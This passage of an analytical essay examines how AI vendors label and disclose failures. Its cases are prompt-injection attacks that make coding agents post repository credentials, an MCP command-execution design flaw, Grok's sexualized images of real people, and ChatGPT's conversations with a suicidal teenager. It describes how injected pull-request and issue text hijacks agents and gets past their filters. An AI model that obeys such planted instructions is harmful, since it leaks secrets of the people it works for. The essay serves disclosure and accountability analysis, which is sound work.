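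The security researcher Aonan Guan found that an outsider could steal these credentials by writing text that the agent reads. *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (Guan, 2026) first describes an attack on Claude Code Security Review, an Anthropic tool that looks for security flaws in pull requests. The attacker puts instructions in a pull request's title. Claude reads the title as part of its task, follows the instructions and posts the credentials in a public comment as a "security finding".

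Guan then made similar attacks work on two other agents, with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. The name "Comment and Control" is a pun on the "command and control" servers that attackers use to direct hijacked machines. This attack doesn't need such a server because the instructions and the stolen credentials both travel through GitHub.

| | Anthropic | Google | GitHub |
|---|---|---|---|
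| Tool | Claude Code Security Review | Gemini CLI Action | Copilot Agent |
| Where the attacker writes | Title of a pull request | Title of an issue and comments on it | Hidden part of an issue |
| First response | Asked for a stronger demonstration | Accepted the report | Closed it as "informative" |
| Severity | 9.3, later 9.4 | None published | None published |
| Payment | $100 in November 2025 | $1,337 | $500 in March 2026 |
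| Repair | Blocked one command and updated the documentation | Added instructions to the system prompt | Was still "exploring" restrictions |
| CVE or public advisory | None | None | None |

Guan's first report, in October 2025, showed only that Claude would run a harmless command for a stranger. Anthropic asked whether the technique could also obtain credentials, and Guan demonstrated that it could (Lyons, 2026, *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds*). Anthropic's reply was better than the one Rehberger got in 2024 from Microsoft, which closed his first report within a day.

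Anthropic then raised the severity to 9.4, slightly above Microsoft's score for EchoLeak, and paid $100. That is very little for a critical flaw, but it is the amount Anthropic's 2026 rules offer for a report that leads the company to describe a risk in its documentation. Much of Anthropic's response was documentation of this kind, which told users to run the tool only on pull requests they trust and to require a maintainer's approval before it runs on an outsider's. Anthropic also changed the code to block the one command Guan had used to list the credentials. Guan says another common command gives the same result, but SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* notes that Guan didn't attempt a full bypass after the fix. Anthropic explained that the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection".

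Google's agent had safety instructions in its prompt, and the researchers got past them with text that imitated a trusted part of the prompt. Google responded by adding more instructions. Guan told SecurityWeek that the agent kept the same tools, so an attacker who gets past the new instructions can do as much as before.

GitHub had done the most to prevent such a theft. Its software removed credentials from the environment where Copilot ran commands, scanned the agent's work for credentials before publishing it, and used a firewall to limit where the agent could send data. Guan got past all three defenses. GitHub closed the report, saying that it was "a known issue" and that it couldn't reproduce the attack. Guan replied with the credential filter's code, extracted from GitHub's product, which showed that GitHub had tried to prevent the leak. GitHub reopened the report and eventually paid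 $500 "as a thank you", but called the problem a "previously identified architectural limitation".

"Known" and "unable to reproduce" can both be true if GitHub knew of the weakness in general but couldn't get Guan's demonstration to run. "Limitation" is harder to justify. A company that builds a filter to keep credentials away from an agent's commands has, in practice, decided to defend that separation. An outsider's text got past that defense and the researchers extracted the credentials, which meets mldangelo's test for a vulnerability. GitHub paid for the report while calling the problem a limitation, which is one of the signs of bias described earlier, although $500 is small enough to be a real thank-you.

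### Users who don't hear about a repair

The three companies paid $1,937 in bounties and published no warnings, so the Anthropic and Google repairs were quiet fixes as defined in the cost model. Such fixes do the most harm to people who don't update.

Projects that use a tool through GitHub Actions can choose which version to run, and many stay on one version until somebody changes it, which developers call pinning. This is often the careful choice, because an automatic update can break a project or bring in malicious code. Guan told Lyons that some users were definitely pinned to a vulnerable version, and that without an advisory they "may never know they are vulnerable – or under attack".

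Large organizations rely on scanners to find such versions. A scanner compares the software a company runs with lists of known vulnerabilities, so it can't flag a flaw that has no CVE, as The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* points out. Another authority can sometimes assign an identifier when the vendor doesn't, but users can't count on that. Anthropic's new documentation doesn't replace a CVE, because its most likely readers are people installing the tool for the first time.

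Copilot Agent is different because it runs on GitHub's machines, where GitHub can change it for everyone at once. Its users still have a reason to want a warning, because repairing the agent doesn't protect a credential that has already been stolen, and the owner has to replace it. The theft may also be hard to notice. In the attack on Claude, the attacker can change the pull request's title back to something innocent, close the request and delete the agent's comment. The credentials may also appear in the activity log, which maintainers rarely read without a reason.

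Nobody has published a count of the projects at risk. By default, GitHub withholds credentials from programs started by an outsider's pull request, so the attack on Claude works only where maintainers have changed that setting or made an exception. The default offers less protection against the Gemini attack, which came through a GitHub issue.

The vendors have a reasonable defense of their silence. An advisory normally identifies a safe version, and no version was safe. Anthropic had blocked one command out of many, and Google had made the attack harder by an unknown amount. Telling users to update could have given them false confidence, and it would have shown attackers where to look while the underlying weakness remained. Anthropic could also argue that it never promised to protect the tool against hostile text and that maintainers decide whose pull requests the tool reads.

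But an advisory can also tell users to change a setting. Anthropic had already put that advice in its documentation but had not sent it to people who were already running the tool. The claim that the tool is only for trusted pull requests is also hard to reconcile with its purpose, since a maintainer has the most reason to want a security review when the code comes from a stranger.

### Two later flaws that got CVEs

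In June 2026, both Claude Code and Gemini CLI, the agents behind two of the tools Guan attacked, received CVEs for related flaws.

Claude Code normally asks the user for permission before its web tool fetches a page. Anthropic had approved some sites in advance, including all of Hugging Face, where anyone can publish an AI model. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), this approval covered pages controlled by attackers, so Claude Code could leak data through them without a permission prompt. The flaw affected versions from 0.2.54 until Anthropic fixed it in 2.1.163. According to the official record, MITRE's *Claude Code* (2026), GitHub assigned the identifier and published it on June 23. GitHub could issue the CVE because it is a CNA, although it had earlier called Copilot's leak a limitation.

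The Gemini flaw was in the code that starts the sandbox. On automated systems, an outsider could supply a settings file that ran commands on the host machine before the sandbox started. Google assigned CVE-2026-12537 itself and published it on June 24 with a severity score of 10, according to Lutra Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026).

Google had warned users about a closely related problem two months earlier. Deeba's *Google Fixes CVSS 10 Gemini CLI Vulnerability Enabling GitHub Issue-Based RCE* describes an attack that also began with a GitHub issue. Pillar Security first reported it on April 16, the day after Guan's publication, and demonstrated it in full on April 20. Google had released patches and a public advisory by April 24. OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026) attributes the problem in that advisory to ways of bypassing both Gemini's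 list of permitted tools and its check on whether to trust a project's files. MITRE's *CVE-2026-12537* lists the same fixed versions as the April patches but credits Elad Meged of Novee Security and Devansh Batham, so several people seem to have found related vulnerabilities at about the same time.

Neither Anthropic nor Google appears to have explained why these flaws qualified for a CVE when Guan's didn't. Severity can't be the reason. Anthropic scored Guan's attack 9.4 and published no CVE, while the Hugging Face flaw, which has one, scores only 6.0 under the newest version of CVSS. (It scores 9.1 under the previous version, according to Wiz's *CVE-2026-54316*, which is another reason to treat these numbers with care.)

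A better explanation is that the later attacks got past a specific protection in the code:

| Flaw | What the attack got past | Public record |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review, 2025 | Only the model's own caution | None |
| Gemini CLI Action | Safety instructions in the prompt | None |
| Copilot Agent | A credential filter, a scanner and a firewall | None |
| Claude Code, June 2026 | The permission prompt for web pages | CVE |
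| Gemini CLI, April 2026 | The trust check and the list of permitted tools | Advisory |
| Gemini CLI, June 2026 | The sandbox | CVE |

A CVE record must say which versions of a product are affected. Engineers can supply this when a permission prompt fails to appear, because they can find the faulty line of code and correct it, but nobody can name a version in which a model no longer tends to follow instructions from untrusted sources.

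Copilot Agent doesn't fit this explanation. Guan bypassed three protections implemented in code, yet GitHub didn't issue a CVE. GitHub's customers had nothing to install, which could be a reason not to issue one, but its parent company, Microsoft, issued a CVE for EchoLeak even though customers had nothing to install there either.

The Anthropic case is also less clear than it appears in the table. Anthropic's security reviewer started Claude with no limits on the commands it could run. One could describe this as a far too broad list of permitted actions, which is almost how the official record classifies the Hugging Face flaw: a "permissive list of allowed inputs". Anthropic could have described Guan's flaw as a configuration mistake, to be fixed by adding the missing limits. Instead, it described the flaw as prompt injection, and so as something the tool was never meant to resist.

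Publicity may also have had some effect. Lyons and others criticized the missing advisories in April, and Google published one within nine days of Lyons's article. Google may also have moved quickly because Pillar had demonstrated an attack on one of Google's own projects, and a flaw that lets strangers run commands on a build server is urgent regardless of press coverage. The dates alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

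The June records help some of the users left exposed by the earlier silence. A project that updates Gemini CLI Action because of CVE-2026-12537 probably also gets Google's quiet fix, along with new limits on the commands the agent can run. The other CVE covers Claude Code itself, so it gives people who pinned an old version of the separate security review tool no particular reason to update that tool.

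### A command in the settings

The second group of researchers, from OX Security, studied the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI models to tools such as databases and calendars. Anthropic created MCP, OpenAI adopted it in March 2025, and Google DeepMind followed. VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* reports that in December 2025 Anthropic donated MCP to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects. OX still directed its demands at Anthropic.

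An application can use MCP to reach a tool on the same computer by starting the tool as a separate program and exchanging text with it, a method called stdio. The application's settings contain the command that starts the tool, and MCP's official code libraries run that command without checking what it does. If the command doesn't start an MCP tool, the library reports an error, but only after the command has run.

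This is harmless if the computer's owner wrote the settings, but if the application lets somebody else write them, that person can run any command on the machine. OX found four ways this can happen.

Some AI development platforms let visitors change the settings through a web page. LangFlow, which IBM owns, let them do this without logging in. Another platform, Flowise, allowed only certain commands as a precaution, but the researchers bypassed the restriction in one step by using an option of an allowed command.

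Coding assistants are exposed because the AI itself can edit the settings. A hostile web page could make Windsurf, one such assistant, add a command and run it without further action by the user. Cursor, Claude Code and Gemini CLI had related weaknesses, but the user had to act first, such as by approving a change. OX submitted a harmless test package to 11 directories from which people download MCP tools, and nine accepted it without a security review.

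OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* traces all of this to "an architectural design decision" in Anthropic's libraries. OX repeatedly asked Anthropic to change the libraries. Nine days after OX first contacted the company in January 2026, Anthropic added a note to MCP's security file recommending caution with stdio but declined to change the protocol.

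Accounts of Anthropic's exact words conflict. OX says Anthropic called the design a secure default and said developers were responsible for checking their inputs. The Register's *AI vendors' response to security flaws* (2026), an opinion column, quotes Anthropic as telling the researchers that the design "does not represent a secure default". According to VentureBeat, the only word Anthropic put on the record was "expected".

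### How OX reached 200,000 servers

OX scanned the internet, found about 7,000 publicly reachable servers with stdio enabled, and extrapolated that as many as 200,000 installations were vulnerable. VentureBeat calls the larger number an estimate near the top of its article, but by the end it writes that OX "documented 200,000 servers".

Even the 7,000 haven't all been shown to be vulnerable. An application with stdio switched on is vulnerable to this attack only if an outsider can influence the command that starts a tool, and a scan can't establish that for thousands of different installations. OX ran commands on six live platforms, which is strong evidence that the danger is real but much weaker evidence of how common it is. The 150 million downloads in OX's title reflect how widely developers use the libraries, but one developer may download a library hundreds of times.

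The CVEs are firmer evidence. OX's list has ten entries but only nine identifiers, because CVE-2026-33224 appears next to two products. OX rated nine of the ten entries critical. It marked LiteLLM, Bisheng and DocsGPT as patched. It marked six other products only as "reported", including Windsurf, whose fix VentureBeat still couldn't confirm on May 1.

All the listed CVEs are for products built on MCP. So the same code is part of a critical vulnerability in LiteLLM and expected behavior in the library LiteLLM got it from. Both labels can be correct if the mistake is letting strangers write the settings, which LiteLLM did and Anthropic didn't.

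### Who does the work when the library stays as it is

Anthropic refused to change the libraries, which left the developers of each product to protect it themselves. OX Security says it made more than 30 separate disclosures, and some went slowly. OX's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* says its researchers reported the LangFlow problem on January 11, 2026, tried repeatedly to reach the maintainers, and got a direct acknowledgment on March 18.

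The companies between Anthropic and the user mostly passed responsibility to others as well. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report* collects their replies. LangChain, which makes a framework for building AI applications, said that application developers were responsible for checking inputs. FastMCP, another framework, said that starting a program this way was "by design, per the MCP specification" and therefore not a vulnerability. Cursor replied that the user has to click "accept". Google called the problem in Gemini CLI a known issue with no fix planned soon.

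One central repair would take less work than many local ones only if it didn't disrupt other projects too much. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 projects use the libraries and 200 of them let outsiders influence the command. Protecting those 200 separately would take 24 hours each, or 4,800 hours in total. Anthropic could instead spend 200 hours changing the libraries, which would make the local repairs unnecessary, but all 10,000 projects would have to adapt to the change.

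| Time each project needs to adapt | Total for the central repair | Total for 200 local repairs |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 2,700 hours | 4,800 hours |
| 28 minutes | About 4,900 hours | 4,800 hours |
| 1 hour | 10,200 hours | 4,800 hours |

The central repair saves work overall only if adapting takes less than about 28 minutes per project. Either way, Anthropic spends 200 hours if it makes the change and none if it doesn't. As with Anderson's banks, the party that could prevent the loss doesn't bear it.

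The table leaves out the projects that never make the repair. If one in ten of the 200 skips it, 20 products remain open to attack, and every new product built on the libraries can have the same flaw. Carter Rees, an AI executive whom VentureBeat interviewed, argued that the failure stops being "a developer mistake" once it recurs in so many independent products.

### Anthropic's argument and what OX sells

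Anthropic's case is stronger than the word "expected" suggests. Stdio is meant to start programs, and a library that starts programs must run the command it receives. According to the reasoning VentureBeat sets out, someone who can write an application's settings already has authority to run commands on that machine, so running one more gives them nothing new. Microsoft reasons the same way about administrators and the Windows kernel. Patch Day Alert's *Anthropic's MCP gives every downstream app unauthenticated RCE* summarizes an argument from the company ARMO Security, which compared stdio to the ordinary commands programmers use to download and install other people's code.

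MCP's own *Security Best Practices* names a malicious startup command as a possible attack. It requires applications with one-click installation to show the user the exact command in full, label it as potentially dangerous and get explicit approval. MCP's *Security Policy* says that stdio "is not a sandbox" and that a malicious tool can already run any code once somebody has started it. But that policy mainly covers attacks between an application and a tool, and it doesn't settle the case where a stranger chooses which program to start.

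Anthropic's assumption about authority holds when a person edits a settings file by hand. It is weaker for coding assistants, which read text by strangers and can edit the same file. When text on a web page causes Windsurf to change its settings, whoever wrote the page gains the user's authority. Windsurf should prevent this, but Anthropic designed the protocol for AI models and could have foreseen that a model would sometimes edit the file.

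OX sells protection against the flaw it describes, and on the page announcing its findings it tells customers that its products now detect unsafe uses of stdio. OX, like Aim after EchoLeak, can sell more protection if the flaw affects everybody. Smimite, whose team ships an MCP server with its own product, thought the report was worth reading but its headline was broader than the technical finding. But OX reported the individual flaws privately and waited months before publishing, and the patches show that several vendors agreed with it about their own products.

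One of several changes OX proposed to the libraries was a list of permitted commands. Flowise had such a list, and OX's researchers got around it by using an option of a permitted command. This weakens the case for such a list and supports Anthropic's reported objection that restricting stdio would only move the attack into the program it starts. A list of complete commands, with every option fixed in advance, would be harder to get around but would also block more legitimate uses.

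OX also suggested a setting that developers would have to switch on before the library ran arbitrary commands, with a name that made the danger obvious. Anthropic's objection is much weaker against this suggestion. The libraries could still start any program, and a developer could adapt by adding one line, which should take much less than 28 minutes. Many developers would probably switch the setting on without thinking, so it would prevent only some of the mistakes. But the warning would be in code that developers have to write, whereas Anthropic's note about caution is in a file they may never open.

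## Grok and ChatGPT: when companies say "misuse" and when they say "bug"

Bounty programs mostly exclude harmful output. When a chatbot edits a photograph to undress a stranger or talks with a teenager about suicide, the person who reports it is usually a journalist, a victim or a lawyer. The company may then owe damages or a fine rather than a bounty, and a plaintiff can quote anything the company has said about the cause.

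### Grok's images of real people

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, which had also bought the social network X and built Grok into it. In July 2025, xAI released an image and video tool with a "spicy" mode that removed protections on adult content, according to Open Terms Archive's *X focuses its automated enforcement on child protection in the UK*. In late December, X users began asking Grok to undress people in photographs, and Grok's account publicly posted the results. KEYT cites research by the AI detection company Copyleaks, which found that the trend may have started with adult performers who wanted pictures of themselves. Almost immediately, other users made the same requests about women who had not consented.

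AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, studied images Grok generated from December 25 to January 1 and found that 53% contained people in "minimal attire", according to Computer Weekly. OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) reports about 3 million sexualized images between December 29 and January 9, of which 23,000 probably depicted minors. These figures are estimates, and not every sexualized picture of a minor meets the legal definition of child sexual abuse material.

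X and Musk responded in three steps:

| January 2026 | Pressure on the company | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 3rd | India orders X to remove obscene material | A warning to users who make illegal content |
| 6th to 9th | Governments around the world protest | Only paying users may generate and edit images |
| 12th to 14th | Britain and California open investigations | Grok's account may no longer edit real people into revealing clothing, whoever asks |

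X at first placed responsibility entirely on users. On January 3, Musk posted that anyone making illegal content with Grok would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content" (IBTimes UK, *'Not Kidding'*). X's government affairs account repeated the warning nearly word for word (The Hitavada, *X To remove illegal content, permanently ban offending users*). X had also prepared new terms of service, reported on January 4 and effective January 15, that made users responsible for the AI content they create (Roboin, *Misuse of Grok image editing on X is surging*, 2026). A legal scholar wrote in the Jamaica Gleaner (2026) that it was unclear whether X had punished anyone.

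At about the same time, Grok's own account posted a different explanation. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) quotes the post: "We've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them." The chatbot generated this text, so although it reads like a company admitting a bug, it is poor evidence of what xAI's engineers had found or what its managers were prepared to admit.

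Brandstätter and Figueiredo (2026) wrote on January 9, in *Can X be captured by European online safety rules*, that X had taken the second step after weeks of political and regulatory backlash. Five days later, according to DW, X announced "technological measures" that applied to everyone, including subscribers.

Pressure explains these changes better than the public facts do. Grok's account was posting thousands of sexualized images an hour on a site the company owned, so X could see on January 3 most of what regulators saw on January 12. Engineers may simply have needed time to build and test a block, and eleven days is fast compared with the months Microsoft took over Copilot. But that doesn't explain why X restricted the function to subscribers, which left it available to anyone who paid. The restriction does fit the view that users are to blame, since a payment makes a user easier to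 trace.

The company's label barely changed even as the product did. Lawfare notes that by January 14 Musk was saying he wasn't aware of any naked underage images made by Grok. In the same post, he said that Grok only produces images when users ask for them, that hostile prompting might sometimes make it do something unexpected, and that the company would then fix the bug. He was using both the misuse and bug explanations, holding users responsible for their requests and treating anything illegal that got through as a bug caused by hacking.

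The fix was also incomplete. Gizmodo pointed out that X had set different rules for people who tagged Grok's account than for people who opened the Grok tab. In June, a Wired investigation found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician still available on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026).

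### Whether regulators blame the design

California's attorney general came closest to calling the images a result of design. *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026) connects them to spicy mode, which xAI had used as a selling point, and describes the outcome as unsurprising. The connection is partly an inference, because spicy mode was five months old by then and the surge followed a newer feature for altering pictures on X. The marketing is better evidence of what xAI was willing to sell than of which code produced the images.

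European regulators can act on an AI failure without deciding whether it was "misuse" or a "bug". Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a very large platform must identify and reduce the risks of its service, including the risk that people will misuse it. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced a case on January 26 about whether X had properly assessed and mitigated the risks of deploying Grok. A company can lose such a case even if every harmful image began with a malicious user. According to PPC Land, the Commission is also examining whether X sent it a risk report before the deployment.

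Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X or a related system. X could presumably answer that Grok is a separate service. The Commission had not decided the case when Vergnolle wrote on December 3.

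Britain's regulator, Ofcom, opened its case on January 12. It welcomed the restrictions of January 14 but said it still wanted to know "what went wrong" (Ofcom (2026)). According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the case was still open on October 14, with no findings. Ofcom had discovered that some accounts could get around X's age checks for pornography, a problem not directly related to the reports about Grok. X fixed this immediately, and Ofcom set aside that part of the case to concentrate on illegal content, without deciding whether X had broken the law. That choice is sensible, but it also shows why a company may fix a failure quickly without settling whether it was a bug or misuse.

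### The case for blaming the users of Grok

X's first position has some merit. Users typed the requests, knew whom they were targeting and often posted the results to humiliate someone. Makers of photo-editing software don't normally answer for what their customers do with it, and the same request can be harmless when it comes from the person in the picture. Punishing offenders also protects victims from the people most likely to try again with another tool. xAI acted on this view in July 2026, when it sued a user over such images while facing lawsuits over them itself, as Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) reported.

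Unlike photo-editing software, Grok made and published the images itself. The women in the photographs couldn't block any requests, but X could block a whole class of them for everyone at once. Anderson's argument about banks and cash machines applies here with little change. "Misuse" is also a strange word for what users appear to have wanted in more than half of a sample of images, although some of those users presumably wanted pictures of themselves or of fictional characters.

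Companies can also use their contracts with users to contest where they are sued, as well as to assign blame. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI over images of her that she says Grok made at other people's request. xAI sued back, arguing that its terms of service required her to bring the case in Texas (Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On*). In a separate proposed class action by women depicted in deepfakes, a California judge refused in September to pause the case or move it to Texas (Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*).

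Some lawmakers are assigning responsibility without waiting for the courts. Since August 1, Minnesota has banned services that let users generate sexual images of people without their consent, and it can fine the companies behind them $500,000. TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026) reports that xAI tried to stop the law and failed. The EU's ban on such tools took effect in early December. In the cost model, these laws raise s, the vendor's share of the harm, whatever the vendor calls the failure.

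### *Raine v. OpenAI*: a product that worked as designed

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. In August his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025) alleges that ChatGPT gave Adam detailed information about methods, discouraged him from letting his family see the signs and offered to draft a note. The complaint describes his death as the predictable result of deliberate design choices, "not a glitch or unforeseen edge case." Calling it a glitch or an edge case might have been the most convenient explanation for OpenAI.

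The Raines point to several of these choices. GPT-4o remembered personal details, imitated empathy and tended to agree with whatever the user expressed. OpenAI's rules required it both to refuse requests about self-harm and to assume that users meant well. OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with over 90% confidence, but no safeguard ended a conversation or alerted anybody. ChatGPT refused requests for copyrighted books, which the Raines take as proof that OpenAI could have made it refuse requests about suicide more firmly.

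Dangerous conversations about suicide are harder to screen for than copyright violations, which weakens the comparison between them. A request for the full text of a book is easy to recognize, and refusing it hurts nobody. But people mention suicide in novels, in essays and in grief, and a chatbot that abruptly ends a conversation with someone in crisis may leave that person worse off. The complaint's figures on testing are more damaging. When OpenAI tested GPT-4o with single questions, the model handled requests for self-harm instructions correctly every time. Adam's conversations were very long, and when OpenAI tested longer conversations at the release of GPT-5, the success rate fell to 73.5%.

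Some of the evidence also supports calling the failure a bug. A classifier scored the last photograph Adam uploaded at 0% for self-harm risk, although the danger in it should have been obvious, which sounds like a malfunction. The Raines have their own reason to prefer "design choice", because they seek punitive damages, which in California require more than a mistake. In October 2025 they amended the complaint to allege that OpenAI had deliberately relaxed its rules on self-harm before Adam's death.

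### OpenAI's answer and its terms of use

OpenAI filed its answer on November 25, 2025. PC Gamer, citing the Guardian, reports that OpenAI attributed Adam's harm at least partly to his "misuse" of ChatGPT and also called his use unauthorized, unintended, unforeseeable and improper. OpenAI relied on terms that forbid using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm or bypassing its safety measures, and that require anyone under 18 to have a parent's permission.

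In addition to citing a broken rule, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). The company also said he had told ChatGPT that he repeatedly reached out to people in his life. If so, a jury might find that ChatGPT was one of several influences and not the decisive one. The complaint concedes that ChatGPT sometimes mentioned crisis resources but calls these mentions perfunctory. The referrals would count for less if ChatGPT also supplied the information Adam was asking for in the same conversations.

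The word "misuse" in a court filing is weaker evidence of what a company believes than the same word in a press release. A defendant who leaves a defense out of its answer to a lawsuit may lose the right to raise it later, so lawyers list every defense that might apply. The list of five kinds of wrong use still sounds callous in a newspaper, and PC Gamer's reaction was typical.

Meanwhile, OpenAI was changing the product. On the day of the lawsuit, it publicly acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. In September it introduced parental controls and announced a system for estimating which users are minors. OpenAI could strengthen its safeguards without believing they had been defective, but its acknowledgment about long conversations comes close to describing the failure in the complaint.

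The complaint and the answer are each side's allegations, not findings by a court. OpenAI has since faced many more suits like the Raines'. Florida sued in June 2026, in a complaint that opens with "Not so" and a citation to OpenAI's page on parental controls (Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026)). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight more state lawsuits announced on October 14. Those eight complaints share lawyers and long identical passages, so they shouldn't count as eight independent judgments that ChatGPT is defective. Two days later, Tech Justice Law (2026), which also represents the Raines, announced three more lawsuits, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

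### What the law does with foreseeable misuse

Under product liability law, a company can be liable even if the customer broke the rules. Carmakers, for example, have to design cars with crashes in mind because they know people will crash, even though nobody is supposed to.

The Raines set out California's two tests for a defective design. A product fails the first if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when someone uses it in an intended or "reasonably foreseeable" way. It fails the second if the dangers of the design outweigh its benefits. Their main claim is strict liability, which doesn't require them to prove that the company was careless.

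The maker owes nothing on such a claim if the user's misuse was the real cause of the harm and was so extraordinary that the maker couldn't reasonably have foreseen it. If the maker could have foreseen the misuse, the claim can still succeed, but a jury may reduce the damages in proportion to the user's fault. For example, if a jury set the damages at $10 million and put 30% of the fault on the user, the maker would pay $7 million.

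Of OpenAI's five labels, "unforeseeable" has the most legal value and is the hardest to prove. OpenAI prohibited using ChatGPT for suicide in its terms, gave the model rules for responding to people who mentioned it, and used software to monitor for it, so the company had evidently anticipated the subject. The prohibition helps OpenAI argue that Adam shared the fault, but makes it harder to argue that nobody could have expected what he did. OpenAI could reply that it foresaw such conversations in general but not a user who persisted through a hundred referrals to help.

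The same reasoning would apply to Grok. X warned users on January 3 about making illegal images, so it could hardly call the images made on January 8 unforeseeable. Musk's warning may have discouraged some users, but it is also evidence that the company knew of the risk by then.

OpenAI has other defenses that don't depend on foreseeability. It can dispute that ChatGPT is a "product", since product liability law developed around physical goods, and it can argue that the design didn't cause the death. American courts have often treated suicide as a separate cause that relieves others of liability, though with exceptions.

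### Why a lawyer avoids the word "defect"

Engineers use "defect" to mean something that needs fixing, but in a design-defect lawsuit the two sides dispute whether there was a defect. A plaintiff can generally use a company's own statements as evidence against it, so an engineer who writes "this was a defect" in a public post helps the plaintiff prove that there was one.

Later plaintiffs can use the same statement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 500 people have similar claims worth $2 million each, and that an admission raises each person's chance of winning from 30% to 40%. The admission would cost the company $100 million on average, fifty times what it might pay a single family. Precedent also accounted for most of the cost of labeling a vulnerability in the cost model, but the sums here are far larger. According to Clubic, SpaceX, which had taken over xAI, estimated the legal risks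 connected with Grok at more than €460 million in its stock market listing documents.

Repairing a product can also create legal risk. California doesn't let plaintiffs use a later repair as proof of negligence, because lawmakers didn't want to discourage repairs. But the state's supreme court ruled in 1974 that this protection doesn't cover strict liability. The Raines have brought both kinds of claim, so their lawyers may try to use OpenAI's new safeguards to show that a safer design was already possible. A careful company will repair the product anyway and describe the work as "strengthening" or "improving", the sort of language OpenAI used about ShadowLeak.

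The Raines' complaint shows how a company's candor can be used against it in a lawsuit. In late April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o flatter its users. It explained that it had not thought enough about how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time, and that the model's answers had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". This was a fairly honest account of a bad design decision. Four months later, the Raines' lawyers quoted it, introduced with the words "OpenAI itself admitted".

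### OpenAI's "bug" of April 2025

In the same week as that explanation, OpenAI described another failure differently. The news site TechCrunch had opened several ChatGPT accounts with birth dates for ages 13 to 17, and found that ChatGPT would write graphic erotica for them and sometimes encouraged them to ask for more. OpenAI said its rules restricted such content to narrow contexts such as science and news, that "a bug" had allowed answers outside those rules, and that it was deploying a fix.

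Calling the failure a bug was convenient for OpenAI. Two months earlier, the company had deliberately made ChatGPT more willing to discuss sensitive subjects and removed some of the warnings it showed users. Without the word "bug", the story would have been that OpenAI had loosened its restrictions for adults without checking what would happen to children. The failure would then have been a result of management's decision, even if nobody wanted it.

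OpenAI's account may well be true. Its published rules prohibited the behavior, no sensible company would choose to write erotica for 13-year-olds, and a general loosening of restrictions that ignored the user's age is an easy mistake to make. By the ordinary definition, a product that departs from its written specification has a bug.

Outsiders could use TechCrunch's tests to check what ChatGPT did and the published rules to check what OpenAI said it wanted, but neither could show the cause. OpenAI didn't identify the faulty component, say when the problem began or give the number of minors affected. The fix couldn't show the cause either, because minors' accounts would start refusing such requests whether OpenAI had corrected a coding error or reversed a policy it regretted.

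### xAI's "unauthorized" change of May 2025

On May 14, 2025, Grok began answering questions about baseball and other unrelated subjects with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. The next day, xAI said someone had bypassed its review process and made an "unauthorized modification" to the instructions for Grok's replies on X at about 3:15 a.m. on May 14. According to xAI, the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, which violated the company's policies.

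A change to the instructions is a very plausible cause. When a model suddenly brings up one subject in every conversation and stops within hours, someone has probably added an instruction and then removed it. Retraining takes longer and usually has less abrupt effects. Some users also got replies from Grok saying that its creators had instructed it to treat the claims as real, but a chatbot's explanation of its own behavior is weak evidence, in May 2025 as in January 2026.

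It is much harder to check whether the modification was unauthorized than whether it happened. xAI didn't name the employee or publish a record of the change. Musk, who grew up in South Africa, had often made similar claims, so people wondered whether somebody had acted on his wishes. The public evidence isn't enough to tell, and an employee may also have guessed what he would like. Three months earlier, an xAI executive had blamed another employee for an instruction that told Grok to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation.

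Even if xAI's account is accurate, the company is still partly responsible, because its review process didn't stop one person from making a change in the middle of the night that affected what Grok told millions of people. xAI accepted that its review had failed and promised stricter review and round-the-clock monitoring.

xAI also began publishing Grok's instructions, which gave outsiders better evidence in the next incident. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic messages, and readers could see that a recent addition to the published instructions told it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. xAI attributed the posts to a code change outside the underlying model, and its apology included some of the instructions involved. Published instructions don't prove what was running at a given moment, but they give readers something to compare with the company's explanation.

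### When each word helps

Each of these words admits something in order to deny something worse:

| Word | What it admits | What it denies | When it is most useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | The harm happened | The product was at fault | Someone wants damages or a fine |
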